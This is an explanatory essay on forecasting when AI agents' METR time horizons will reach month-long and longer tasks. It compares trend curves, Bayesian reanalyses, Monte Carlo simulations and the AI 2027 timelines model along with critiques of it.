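A prior on the date of a slowdown is easier to connect to evidence, because the usual reasons for expecting one are events that would happen at a particular time, such as an end to the rapid growth of spending on chips. Kwa and colleagues named slower growth in computing power as the main thing that could slow the trend, though better algorithms could partly offset it. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and shows how the forecast changes if the doubling time lengthens to a year on a given date.

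| Target | No slowdown | Slowdown in November 2028 | Slowdown in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | July 2027 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 2,000 hours | July 2028 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 250,000 hours | September 2030 | October 2034 | early 2037 |

The forecaster then needs a probability for each date the slowdown could begin. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude starting point. If an event hasn't happened in n years, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next year at 1 / (n + 2). The frontier horizon has grown for almost eight years without a lasting slowdown, so the rule gives about a 10% chance each year that one begins. At that rate, there is a 6% chance that the slowdown begins before the horizon reaches a working month, 16% before a working year, and 33% before 125 working years. If the yearly chance is 30%, these figures become 20%, 45% and 74%.

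The rule gives a slowdown the same chance every year, which is hard to defend here. Davidson's argument suggests that the chance is low now and will be higher once computing power stops growing so fast. *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, predicted that the extra growth from reinforcement learning would fade as early as 2026. The forecaster also has to choose how fast time horizons grow after the slowdown. If they stop growing completely, there is some probability that they never reach the target.

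A prior on the ceiling's height has to start at the present frontier, because the horizon can't already be above its ceiling. Ceilings only slightly higher are also unlikely, since growth would have slowed visibly by now. With an 80-hour ceiling, for example, a frontier of 40 hours would be at the inflection point, and doublings would already take twice as long as they did at first. The data don't help to choose between ceilings more than a few times higher than the frontier.

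A neutral-looking choice is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the ceiling, so that each tenfold range gets the same weight. Between 40 and 400,000 hours, this puts 16% of the probability below a working month and 42% below a working year. Raising the upper end to 40 million hours cuts both figures by about a third, to 10% and 28%, and nobody has a principled way to choose the upper end.

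The kind of task can inform the prior independently of the data. According to Newsroom America, developers find reinforcement learning harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A forecaster could reasonably expect growth in horizons to slow earlier for that kind of work than for the checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

The other comes from Cotra, who points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Teams routinely split work that would take one person a month, but splitting the debugging of one failing test among several people doesn't help. If that holds for AI agents, then agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep working on projects of any size by handing pieces to each other, and a ceiling at a few hundred or a few thousand hours would make little sense. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because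 dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. The more it works, the more probability should move from ceilings in the middle of the range to ceilings below about 80 hours or to no ceiling at all.

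## Testing which curve the data support

The measured horizons count against both a sharp acceleration and an early ceiling, but they can't yet distinguish a steady doubling time of about four months from one that is slowly shrinking. Forecasters have tried to choose between the curves by comparing how closely each fits the horizons already measured, and by checking old forecasts against newer models. Comparisons of fit use thousands of task results but provide little evidence about future horizons. Checking old forecasts tests predictions directly, but there have been very few such checks.

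### METR's comparison and a corrected hyperbola

Kwa and colleagues fitted a linear trend, a hyperbola and an exponential to the time horizons of 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and the hyperbola fitted poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variance with only two parameters.

METR had a different reason for leaving out milder forms of acceleration. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself has an exponential term, includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it can't fit worse. But with only 12 models, METR thought an extra parameter was more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. So METR rejected the hyperbola because that curve fitted badly, but left out milder acceleration to keep the curve simple. Its page of current estimates gives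 only the first reason for not fitting a superexponential trend.

The hyperbola probably fit poorly because METR held its exponent k at a low value. If k is free to vary, a hyperbola can match an exponential as closely as the data require, because its end date moves further away as k rises. The poor fit therefore doesn't rule out hyperbolas in general.

In August 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a post on LessWrong reported that hyperbolas fitted the time horizons better than an exponential. A hyperbola with k = 2 had about a sixth of the exponential's squared error (0.21 against 1.29). Another user read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. It then scored both on the horizons themselves, so only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise the error used for scoring. When the user fitted both curves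 to the raw horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, half the hyperbola's. On logarithms, the hyperbola did far worse. The original poster accepted the correction and added it at the top of the post. The error table that Ge and colleagues published for their levelling-off curve mixes scales in the same way.

One of the post's own results had already pointed towards the exponential. The hyperbola's error kept falling as k rose, until k reached 40. At that value, each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the one before, so nobody could tell the curve from an exponential over a few years.

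The post also calculated that its hyperbolas would become infinite in November 2025 for k = 1, in May 2026 for k = 2 and on November 15, 2026 for k = 3. Its author thought larger exponents were implausible. All three dates have passed. Five days after the last one, METR published its new measurements, with a reported frontier of about 40 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for a hyperbola on a human-relative measure but concedes that the case for one on METR's own measure is not yet strong.

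### A joint model of tasks and agents

Jonas Moss's reanalysis from early 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested more shapes and did so in a single model. METR estimates each agent's horizon and then fits a line to the estimates as if they were exact. Moss fitted the task results and the trend together, using item-response theory:

chance of success = σ( discrimination × (ability − difficulty) )

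Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong agents from weak ones. A task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of its human time, plus a random deviation for that task. An agent's ability is the value of a trend curve on its release date, plus a random deviation for that agent, because models released on the same day can differ. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for each unknown number and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

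Moss ran this model on the TH1.1 data, which then ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and changed only the trend curve, using a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a levelling-off curve. All four described the past almost equally well, with Brier scores of about 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome. However, the curves gave quite different forecasts for a 50% horizon.

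| Trend curve | One month, mean date | 95% interval | 125 years, mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

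The levelling-off curve is missing from the table because it almost never reached either target. The same results therefore fit both a curve that reaches month-long tasks in 2027 and one that levels off before reaching them.

The reanalysis does not define "month", but its dates fit a calendar month of 730 hours. Its straight line doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month in September 2028, so in December 2025 it was 7.7 doublings below that target. That puts the line at about 3.5 hours in December 2025 if a month is 730 hours, which is close to what METR was measuring, but at only 48 minutes if it is a working month of 167 hours, which is far too low. Using a working month as the target moves the straight line's date about nine months earlier, to December 2027, and the quadratic's about six months earlier, to around May 2027, so the gap between them shrinks from ten months to seven.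 If the reanalysis also uses calendar years, its 125 years are 1.1 million hours.

Moss tried a fifth curve that becomes infinite on an unknown date. The posterior distribution for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the data contributed almost nothing to the forecast. The reanalysis stresses that priors matter for the other curves too. Yet AI coding tools chose the priors, and Moss did not check how the results change under different ones, reasoning that there was plenty of data. That reasoning is fair for the task difficulties, which are estimated from thousands of runs, but weaker for the bend in the trend, which is estimated from about 20 agents.

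Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 and that most of the curves would fit the early models badly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted the curves to the old and new suites combined. They again fit almost equally well, but including the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink in the data that no single smooth curve followed well.

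Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later fitted the broken line that Moss had skipped to save computing time. The break fell in early 2024, and the line was more than seven times as steep afterward. Korenblit also used stacking, which weights the curves in a blend so that it best predicts held-out results. In a blend with the straight line, the broken line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well.

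A separate dispute concerned the 80% horizon. In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Moss calculated that agents' 80% horizons are about a tenth as long for a task picked at random as for one of average difficulty, and concluded that METR's figures were far too high. Kwa answered that METR's method comes closer to measuring the horizon for a random task, and Moss withdrew the claim that it measures the horizon for an average one. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss got such short horizons by counting noise in METR's estimated task times as real variation in difficulty.

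The dispute affects the forecast dates. On the straight line, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for a randomly chosen one. This 20-month gap is twice the gap between the straight line and the quadratic for the 50% horizon.

### What held-out task results can test

A line whose slope rises sevenfold and a straight line score almost the same because of how the scores are calculated. Statistical software removes one result, predicts it from all the others, and records the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. It repeats this for every result and adds up the logarithms to get the score, called ELPD-LOO. A higher score is better.

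The scores of Moss's four curves differed by at most about six points on TH1.1 and about three on the combined data. Roughly 20 agents and 228 tasks make about 4,500 pairs of agent and task, so six points is a difference of just over 0.1% in the probability given to each pair's result. Korenblit used the same kind of score to compare distributions for the human completion times, and the best one, which was heavy-tailed, scored 67 points better than the runner-up.

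Suppose GPT-5's result on one eight-hour task is missing. The statistical model predicts it from GPT-5's results on the other 227 tasks and other agents' results on that task. The trend curve adds only a rough estimate of how able a model released in August 2025 should be, and GPT-5's other results largely override that estimate. Any curve that passes near the data points will therefore give about the same prediction, whatever it does after 2025. So forecasters should expect the curves to nearly tie on this test even if one of them is wildly wrong about the future.

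The cross-validation by Nguyen and Fithian tests the trend even less. They compared success curves, and their fits make no use of release dates.

Leaving out a whole agent is a harder test, because the curve must predict that agent's time horizon without any of its results. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, did this before METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview. Donahue fit six curves relating the horizons of 19 models to a score combining many benchmarks, instead of to release dates, and used them to predict Mythos's horizon. In the table, the leave-one-out error is the median percentage by which a curve missed the horizon of a model left out of the fit.

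| Curve | R² | Leave-one-out error | Predicted horizon for Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 hours |
| Broken line | 0.972 | 18% | 16.8 hours |
| Levelling-off | 0.970 | 26% | 11.8 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 hours |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 hours |
| Power law | 0.906 | 17% | 10.1 hours |

The cubic fits the data most closely and the power law least closely, but the power law best predicted models left out of the fit. The cubic turns downwards beyond the data and gives Mythos a shorter horizon than the weaker Opus 4.6. Leave-one-out error doesn't settle the forecast either, because the broken line and the power law differ by only one percentage point in that error while their predictions differ by a factor of 1.7. Most of the models left out were within the range of the others, whereas Mythos was beyond it. When Donahue used only the models released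 since OpenAI's o1, the straight line and the quadratic both gave about 16 hours.

METR's measurement could not settle the matter either, because its suite could not reliably tell 17 hours from 27.

To test extrapolation in time, a forecaster has to fit each curve only to models released before a cut-off date, forecast the horizons of later models, and score the forecasts with the same logarithmic rule. A new model's own results then can't influence the curve used to forecast it. The sample is tiny, because the test scores a handful of releases instead of thousands of task results. The errors are also correlated, because a curve that is too low in spring will usually be too low in autumn.

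### Forecasts checked against later models

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a chart in which an accelerating curve for the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of that year. In August, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. tdko called this strong evidence against the curve, because a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon seemed very unlikely to appear by December. One of the forecast's authors replied that the line on the chart was a simplified version of their model, though it was reasonable to judge them on it. This author thought the GPT-5 result did not strongly contradict the model's central accelerating path, which led to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

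By the end of the year the best 80% horizon was GPT-5.2's 66 minutes, according to the figures that Donahue collected. The curve's forecast was 3.6 times as high. Even that understates the error, because METR had meanwhile changed its suite, which raised GPT-5's figure from 25 minutes to 38. On the new suite, o3 had an 80% horizon of 30 minutes in April 2025. From o3 to GPT-5.2, the horizon doubled every seven months, the same as the old long-run pace.

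ryan_greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The forecasts that failed in 2025 were therefore those that expected a sudden acceleration.

In 2026, by contrast, forecasts at first looked too low. Late in 2025, when METR's longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff were polled informally. On average, they gave a 68% probability that the frontier would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours. In March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

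The reported 40 hours in November matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January. Reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take another 1.3 doublings in six weeks. If the new suite is comparable with the old one, the January forecast was low but reasonable, and the March revision gave too much weight to one strong model. Todd had given the same measurement less weight in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the trend line at 50% success and well within its interval.

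Exponential fits have also underestimated progress on hacking tasks. In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that models' time horizons on these tasks were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not say whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

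Moss's reanalysis used no data after December 2025, so later results can test its curves. Working back from the arrival dates, with a month taken as 730 hours, gives about 22 hours for the straight line on November 20, 2026, and 40 to 50 for the quadratic. Which curve the reported 40 hours favours depends on a correction that nobody can measure well, because the curves run through the middle of all the agents in the data and record-setting models lie above the middle. Without the correction, the result is closer to the quadratic. GPT-5.2, at 5.9 hours, was 1.7 times as high as the straight line when it came out. If the best model of November 2026 stood out by the same factor, the straight line implies 37 hours and the quadratic 68 to 85, so the result is closer to the straight line.

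All these checks rest on very few independent tests. The clearest new records since the end of 2025 are Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (which was at the limit of the task suite), and the models in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues (which used different tasks). A single release can be very misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, but its horizon was 5.8 hours, less than half as long and slightly below that of GPT-5.2. The measured pace also depends on the starting model. The horizon doubled every 3.5 months from GPT-5.1's 3.7 hours in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later, but every 5.5 months when measured from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The AISI series adds different tasks but tests the same models, so one unusually good model shifts both charts.

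### When the data could decide

How long it will take to tell the curves apart depends on how strong the acceleration is. A horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026, with a first doubling of four months, would have reached 62 hours by November 20 on a straight line, 71 hours with a doubling factor d of 0.9, and 89 hours with d = 0.8. The reported figure is 40 hours, well below all three, so the assumed starting pace was probably too fast. That error is much larger than the 15% difference between the straight line and the d = 0.9 curve.

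The table continues the calculation. Its last two columns show the estimated bend divided by its standard error when a quadratic is fitted to the models released since February 2026. They assume that a new frontier model appears every three months and that horizons scatter around their trend by 0.3 doublings. By convention, a ratio above 2 counts as evidence of a bend.

| Months after February 2026 | d = 1 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 | Bend in standard errors, d = 0.95 | Bend in standard errors, d = 0.9 |
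|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 hours | 108 hours | 125 hours | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 272 hours | 376 hours | 613 hours | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 768 hours | 1,490 hours | 4,980 hours | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2,170 hours | 6,880 hours | 110,000 hours | 2.1 | 8.3 |

After a year the straight line and the curve with d = 0.9 differ by a factor of 1.3, much less than the factor of about two in each direction that METR (2026) gives as the typical error for a single horizon. After two years they differ by a factor of 6.5. The difference passes a factor of 2 at about 17 months, in July 2027, but a forecaster who doesn't know the starting pace needs longer to tell the curves apart, because a slightly steeper straight line can match much of the bend. In the simulated fits, the evidence for d = 0.9 passes two standard errors after about 21 months, in November 2027. For d = 0.95 that takes about 30 months,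 until August 2028.

By November 2027 the horizon on the accelerating curve would be about 1,600 hours. That curve would have passed a working month in March 2027 and the straight line in May, so month-long tasks would arrive before the data show which curve is right. The data would still distinguish the curves in time to help forecast the 125-year target, which even the accelerating curve doesn't reach until September 2028.

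These waiting times are optimistic because the scatter may be larger than the 0.3 doublings assumed. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were released on the same day with time horizons a full doubling apart, and a scatter of 0.6 doublings would halve the evidence in the table. Models from before 2026 would add information only if they followed the same curve. They show that the doubling time fell around 2024, but a straight line with a change in slope explains that as well as a smooth acceleration does, and the two curves diverge only afterwards.

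Measurements may not keep up with the growth in horizons. Measuring a horizon of several hundred hours requires tasks of that length and human completion times for them. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Timing two people on each of ten tasks that take a working month would require 3,340 hours, and if growth is accelerating, the best models would already be too capable for those tasks to measure by late 2027.

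## Simulating a range of arrival dates

Forecasters may not know which curve is right until after the nearest targets have arrived, so they have to give a range of dates. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random, computes an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The width of the range depends mostly on which inputs the forecaster varies. METR's 2025 simulation varied the data but kept the trend straight, and its 80% interval was two years wide. The simulation behind *AI 2027* also varied the trend and gave an interval of about 14 years, although for a more distant target.

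### The procedure

1. Draw an anchor horizon from a distribution that reflects measurement error, such as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm) centred on the 40 hours reported for November 20, 2026.
2. Draw a present doubling time, T.
3. Draw a doubling factor, d.
4. Draw a target horizon, or keep it fixed if the question defines it, as with a working month of 167 hours.
5. Count the doublings, n = log2(target / anchor). The waiting time is T × n if d is 1 and T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) otherwise. Add it to the anchor date.
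6. Repeat steps 1 to 5, typically 10,000 times, and sort the dates.
7. Report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the share of runs that never reach the target.

For example, one run might draw an anchor of 30 hours, a doubling time of 4.5 months and a d of 0.95. Reaching a working month then takes 2.5 doublings, or 10.7 months, so this run's arrival date is in October 2027.

With this formula, every run eventually reaches the target, because a d above 1 only delays this. A run can fail to reach it only if the forecaster also samples something that stops growth, such as a ceiling below the target. Many forecasters instead choose a cut-off such as 2050 and report later dates as "after 2050".

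Runs that never reach the target have to stay in the count. If 2,000 of 10,000 runs never reach it, the median is still the 5,000th date in the sorted list, which is the 62.5th percentile of the runs that do arrive. Dropping the 2,000 would make the median too early. The average date can't be used because it doesn't exist if any run never arrives.

Ten thousand runs are enough, because their median will usually lie within one percentile point of the median of infinitely many runs. Running more can't correct a badly chosen input.

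### Inputs that have to move together

Drawing each input separately is easiest, but it produces implausible combinations. The clearest case is the anchor and the doubling time. If both come from a fitted line, a line that is too steep also ends too high, because it pivots around the middle of the data, so a high anchor should go with a short doubling time. With nine models over two years, three doublings a year and a scatter of 0.3 doublings, the correlation between the line's slope and its height at the end is about 0.84. Drawing the two independently makes the 80% interval for getting from 12 hours to a working month about a quarter too narrow, 2.8 months wide instead of 3.7.

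The present doubling time T and the doubling factor d depend on each other, because together they imply how horizons grew in the past. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours seven years later. If d has been constant since 2019, only one value of T fits both points for each value of d. The table compares waiting times from 12 hours in February 2026 for these matched pairs with the waiting times when T is set to four months for every d.

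| d | Matched T | Months to 167 hours, matched T | Months to 250,000 hours, matched T | Months to 167 hours, T = 4 | Months to 250,000 hours, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 months | 22 | 84 | 15 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 months | 14 | 40 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 months | 8 | 18 | 13 | 31 |

The choice of d moves the forecast date for a time horizon of one working month by two months if T is fixed, but by 14 months if T and d are drawn as matched pairs. For a horizon of 125 working years, the range is 26 months with T fixed and 66 months with matched pairs. Drawing T and d independently therefore makes the shape of the curve look less important than it is.

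Matched pairs can also rule out some combinations. The pair with d = 0.9 would have reached a working month by early October 2026, but the frontier was reportedly at 40 hours in November. By then, the pair with d = 1 would have reached 37 hours and the middle pair 71. This check is rough because both measurements are uncertain, and it relies on the strong assumption that d has never changed. A forecaster who thinks the pace changed in 2024 should match T and d to the data since then.

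Models share much of the measurement error in their time horizons, so a simulation should draw one error and apply it to all of them. Independent errors for each model would largely cancel out.

The target can also depend on d if it stands for a milestone instead of a fixed number of hours. One argument for a d below 1 is that a year's work takes largely the same skills as a month's. Someone who believes this should also expect a shorter horizon to be enough to replace a human programmer, and so should pair low values of d with low targets.

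### METR's sensitivity analysis

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues simulated when the exponential trend would reach a horizon of one working month. They tested each source of noise separately, randomly perturbing the data 10,000 times, refitting the trend and recording the date each time. In three tests they resampled the tasks, the runs and the models. In a fourth they varied their own methods, using ten combinations of task weights and regularisation strength. In a fifth they multiplied the length of every task by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had seen in human completion times.

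The central estimate was mid-2029. The paper's discussion gives the 80% interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, while its introduction gives a later end, mid-2031. The range is narrow because the analysis puts little probability on horizons doubling much more slowly than once every eight months. When the researchers used only the models from 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in late 2026 and 2027, but they had little confidence in this version because it rested on seven models.

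Some of the perturbations were too small. The random factors applied to task lengths were independent across tasks, so they mostly averaged out. By ErnestScribbler's later calculations, an error shared by all tasks, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the whole interval by about eight months in either direction. The range of regularisation strengths stopped short of zero, so it left out the correction METR made a year later, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about two months of progress at the old pace.

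Kwa and colleagues deliberately left out future changes in the trend and doubts about external validity (whether results on their tasks carry over to real work), which they say account for most of their uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, including both would widen the 80% interval from two years to at least 2.8. They also warn that real forecasts will have larger errors than this extrapolation.

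Growth has since been fast enough that the forecast now looks too late. A horizon that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours, a working month, in mid-2029 would have been about seven hours in November 2026. If it reached 167 hours in mid-2028, the early end of the interval, it would have been about 23 hours. The reported figure is 40 hours. Even if growth immediately returned to the 207-day doubling time, the horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2028, before the interval begins. The version with seven models, which METR trusted least, has held up better.

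External validity is harder to simulate, but a forecaster can draw a value for the gap between the task suite and real work and multiply the target horizon by it. Naam estimates that gap at 33 times for work inside OpenAI, at 80% success. If the same ratio held at 50%, a model would need a horizon of about 5,500 hours on the suite before it could do half of a company's month-long tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would move the date from July 2027 to January 2029. Naam also argues that the gap widened between June and October 2026, and if so, the forecaster would have to draw a rate of widening too. These are a commentator's estimates from a few months of company data, but they show that this one omitted input could move the date by 18 months, most of the width of METR's interval.

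### The AI 2027 simulation

*AI 2027* came with a simulation that did let the trend change. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, which they defined as an AI able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, at 30 times the speed. The company also had to be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, on 5% of its computing power. Their simpler method extended METR's trend for the 80% horizon, with these inputs:

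- **Anchor:** 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no uncertainty.
- **Present doubling time:** a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9.
- **Horizon required:** a median of ten working years for Eli Lifland, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years, and a median of 1.5 months for Nikola Jurkovic.
- **Cost and speed:** a median of four more months to make the AI cheap and fast enough.
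- **Unreleased models:** about 1.2 months off the date, because companies have their best models before the public does.

Each run also used a randomly drawn shape for the trend. In an accelerating run, each doubling took 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), and in a slowing run it took 10% more. The table shows the probability of each shape and the dates that follow from Lifland's median inputs and a start in April 2025.

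| Shape | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Months to a ten-year horizon, without AI speed-ups | Superhuman coder, with AI speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 45% | 40% | 37 | December 2026 |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | 73 | July 2028 |
| Slowing | 10% | 10% | 168 | August 2032 |

The last column includes a second kind of acceleration for all three shapes, because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. In Lifland's median case, AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. The simulation averaged the faster algorithmic progress with the growth of computing power, which AI did not speed up. This roughly halved every waiting time and made the trend superexponential even in runs labelled "exponential".

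Lifland's median date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039, and the most likely year was 2026. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2033, although Jurkovic required a horizon 80 times shorter than Lifland did.

They trusted a longer method more. It estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as coping with large codebases and working without automatic feedback. This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics, the medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

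Some of the simulated runs can now be checked against measurements. For November 2026, the accelerating run with Lifland's median inputs and AI speed-ups gives an 80% horizon of about one working year, and the exponential run gives about 11 hours. The reported 50% horizon is 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth of 50% ones, which suggests an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The exponential run was close, and the accelerating run was eight doublings too high. Accelerating runs that drew a much longer first doubling time could still be on track. A forecaster who saves the whole path of each run, not just its arrival date, can discard paths that don't fit later measurements.

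### A date that ignored the starting point

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long review of the code, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It showed that the accelerating curve becomes infinite after T / (1 − d) months, regardless of the present horizon or the target. With a T of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, this happens 45 months after the start, at the end of 2028. Every accelerating run with those values therefore had to reach a superhuman coder by then, not counting any allowance for cost and speed.

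A Reddit user tested how much the starting horizon matters by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulated dates still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The change adds 36 doublings, which take 13 years on an exponential trend with a doubling time of 4.5 months but delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months on the accelerating curve. The required horizon also made little difference. Lifland's interval for it ran from one month to 1,200 years, and the accelerating curve reaches the two ends 13 months apart, compared with more than five years apart on the exponential trend.

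titotal also objected that the anchor and the 10% had no uncertainty at all, although the 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model. A further objection concerned the choice of formula. With METR's data, titotal fitted the accelerating curve (at 8.4% per doubling) and a different accelerating curve with the same number of parameters. The two were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Varying the parameters of only one of these curves would never produce the other's forecast.

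The AI Futures Project answered at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives its views as of December 2025. It agreed that many curves fit the past and that the infinite date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. It disagreed that this was a flaw in the curve. In its view the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the starting doubling time:

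T = T₀ × d^log2(h / h₀)

Here h₀ and T₀ are the original anchor and doubling time, and h is the new anchor. With d = 0.9, halving the anchor makes the first doubling take 11% longer. For an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon, the first doubling would take 16 years and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, and it gives a practical rule for step 2 of the procedure. The code had not applied the rule, because its doubling time was independent of its anchor. That did no harm only because the anchor was fixed. A forecaster who draws the anchor from Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and keeps the two independent would repeat the mistake. With d = 0.9, the first doubling time should be about 1.5 times as long at the bottom of that interval as at the top.

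The project conceded other errors. titotal had run the model backwards and found that it implied implausibly slow AI research in 2022, which turned out to come from a bug in the code for AI speed-ups. Fixing it moved Lifland's median date by nine months. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, and the project paid both critics $500. The median from the time-horizon method moved like this:

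| Version | Lifland's median date |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 |
| After the bug fix | November 2029 |

The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the delay in May came from a better account of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months. Making the 10% uncertain added only one month, because draws above and below 10% largely cancel out at the median. They affect the earliest and latest dates much more.

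Together, these corrections moved the median by 27 months, more than the full width of METR's 80% interval. The new median was still well inside Lifland's original interval, which is some support for using wide intervals. But running more simulations could not have revealed the bug, because every run contained it.

The project wrote that it should have given the accelerating shape a probability above 45%, mainly because it expects AI to reach an infinite horizon eventually. Lifland also tried to estimate d from personal experience of programming, without knowing what the answers would imply. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing the latter with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. The project chose a median of 0.92 for its next model because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

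Those two answers suggest that d falls as horizons grow, which the formula does not allow. Starting from 40 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time, a constant d of 0.92 gives a horizon of 125 working years in April 2029. If d is 0.93 up to a working month and 0.7 after that, the horizon reaches that length a year earlier. Lifland presents the answers only as one person's intuitions, but the one-year difference shows how much a simulation can depend on a formula chosen for its simplicity.

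titotal's broadest complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The project replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, for instance whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model together with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is reasonable as long as the reader knows which parts of the distribution come from data. In this simulation, the data supplied the anchor and part of the doubling time, and the forecasters supplied the rest.

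### Random variation in the growth rate

Each run of the simulations above follows a smooth curve after its inputs are drawn, but real progress is faster in some years than in others. ryan_greenblatt's estimates correspond to 2.0 doublings a year in 2024 and 2.7 in the first months of 2025. The frontier time horizon then doubled 3.4 times in a year, from GPT-5.1's 3.7 hours in November 2025 to the reported 40 hours. These three rates average 2.7 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

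J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out what such variation does to forecasts in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* They used historical data on 53 technologies, mostly records of cost, and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks stay. If a forecaster estimates the average from m past years and then forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

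σ² × (τ + τ² / m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term is the sum of the shocks still to come. The second arises because the forecaster does not know the true average, and this error grows with every year of the forecast. The two are equal when the forecast looks exactly as far ahead as the data go back. Before that the shocks matter more, and beyond it the doubt about the average does.

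They tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, using a few years of data before each date, and comparing the forecasts with what followed. Good years tend to follow good years, which makes errors larger than in the formula above. Once they allowed for this, the errors for very different technologies fell on nearly the same curve. They also found that technologies that improved faster varied more, and AI time horizons have grown very fast.

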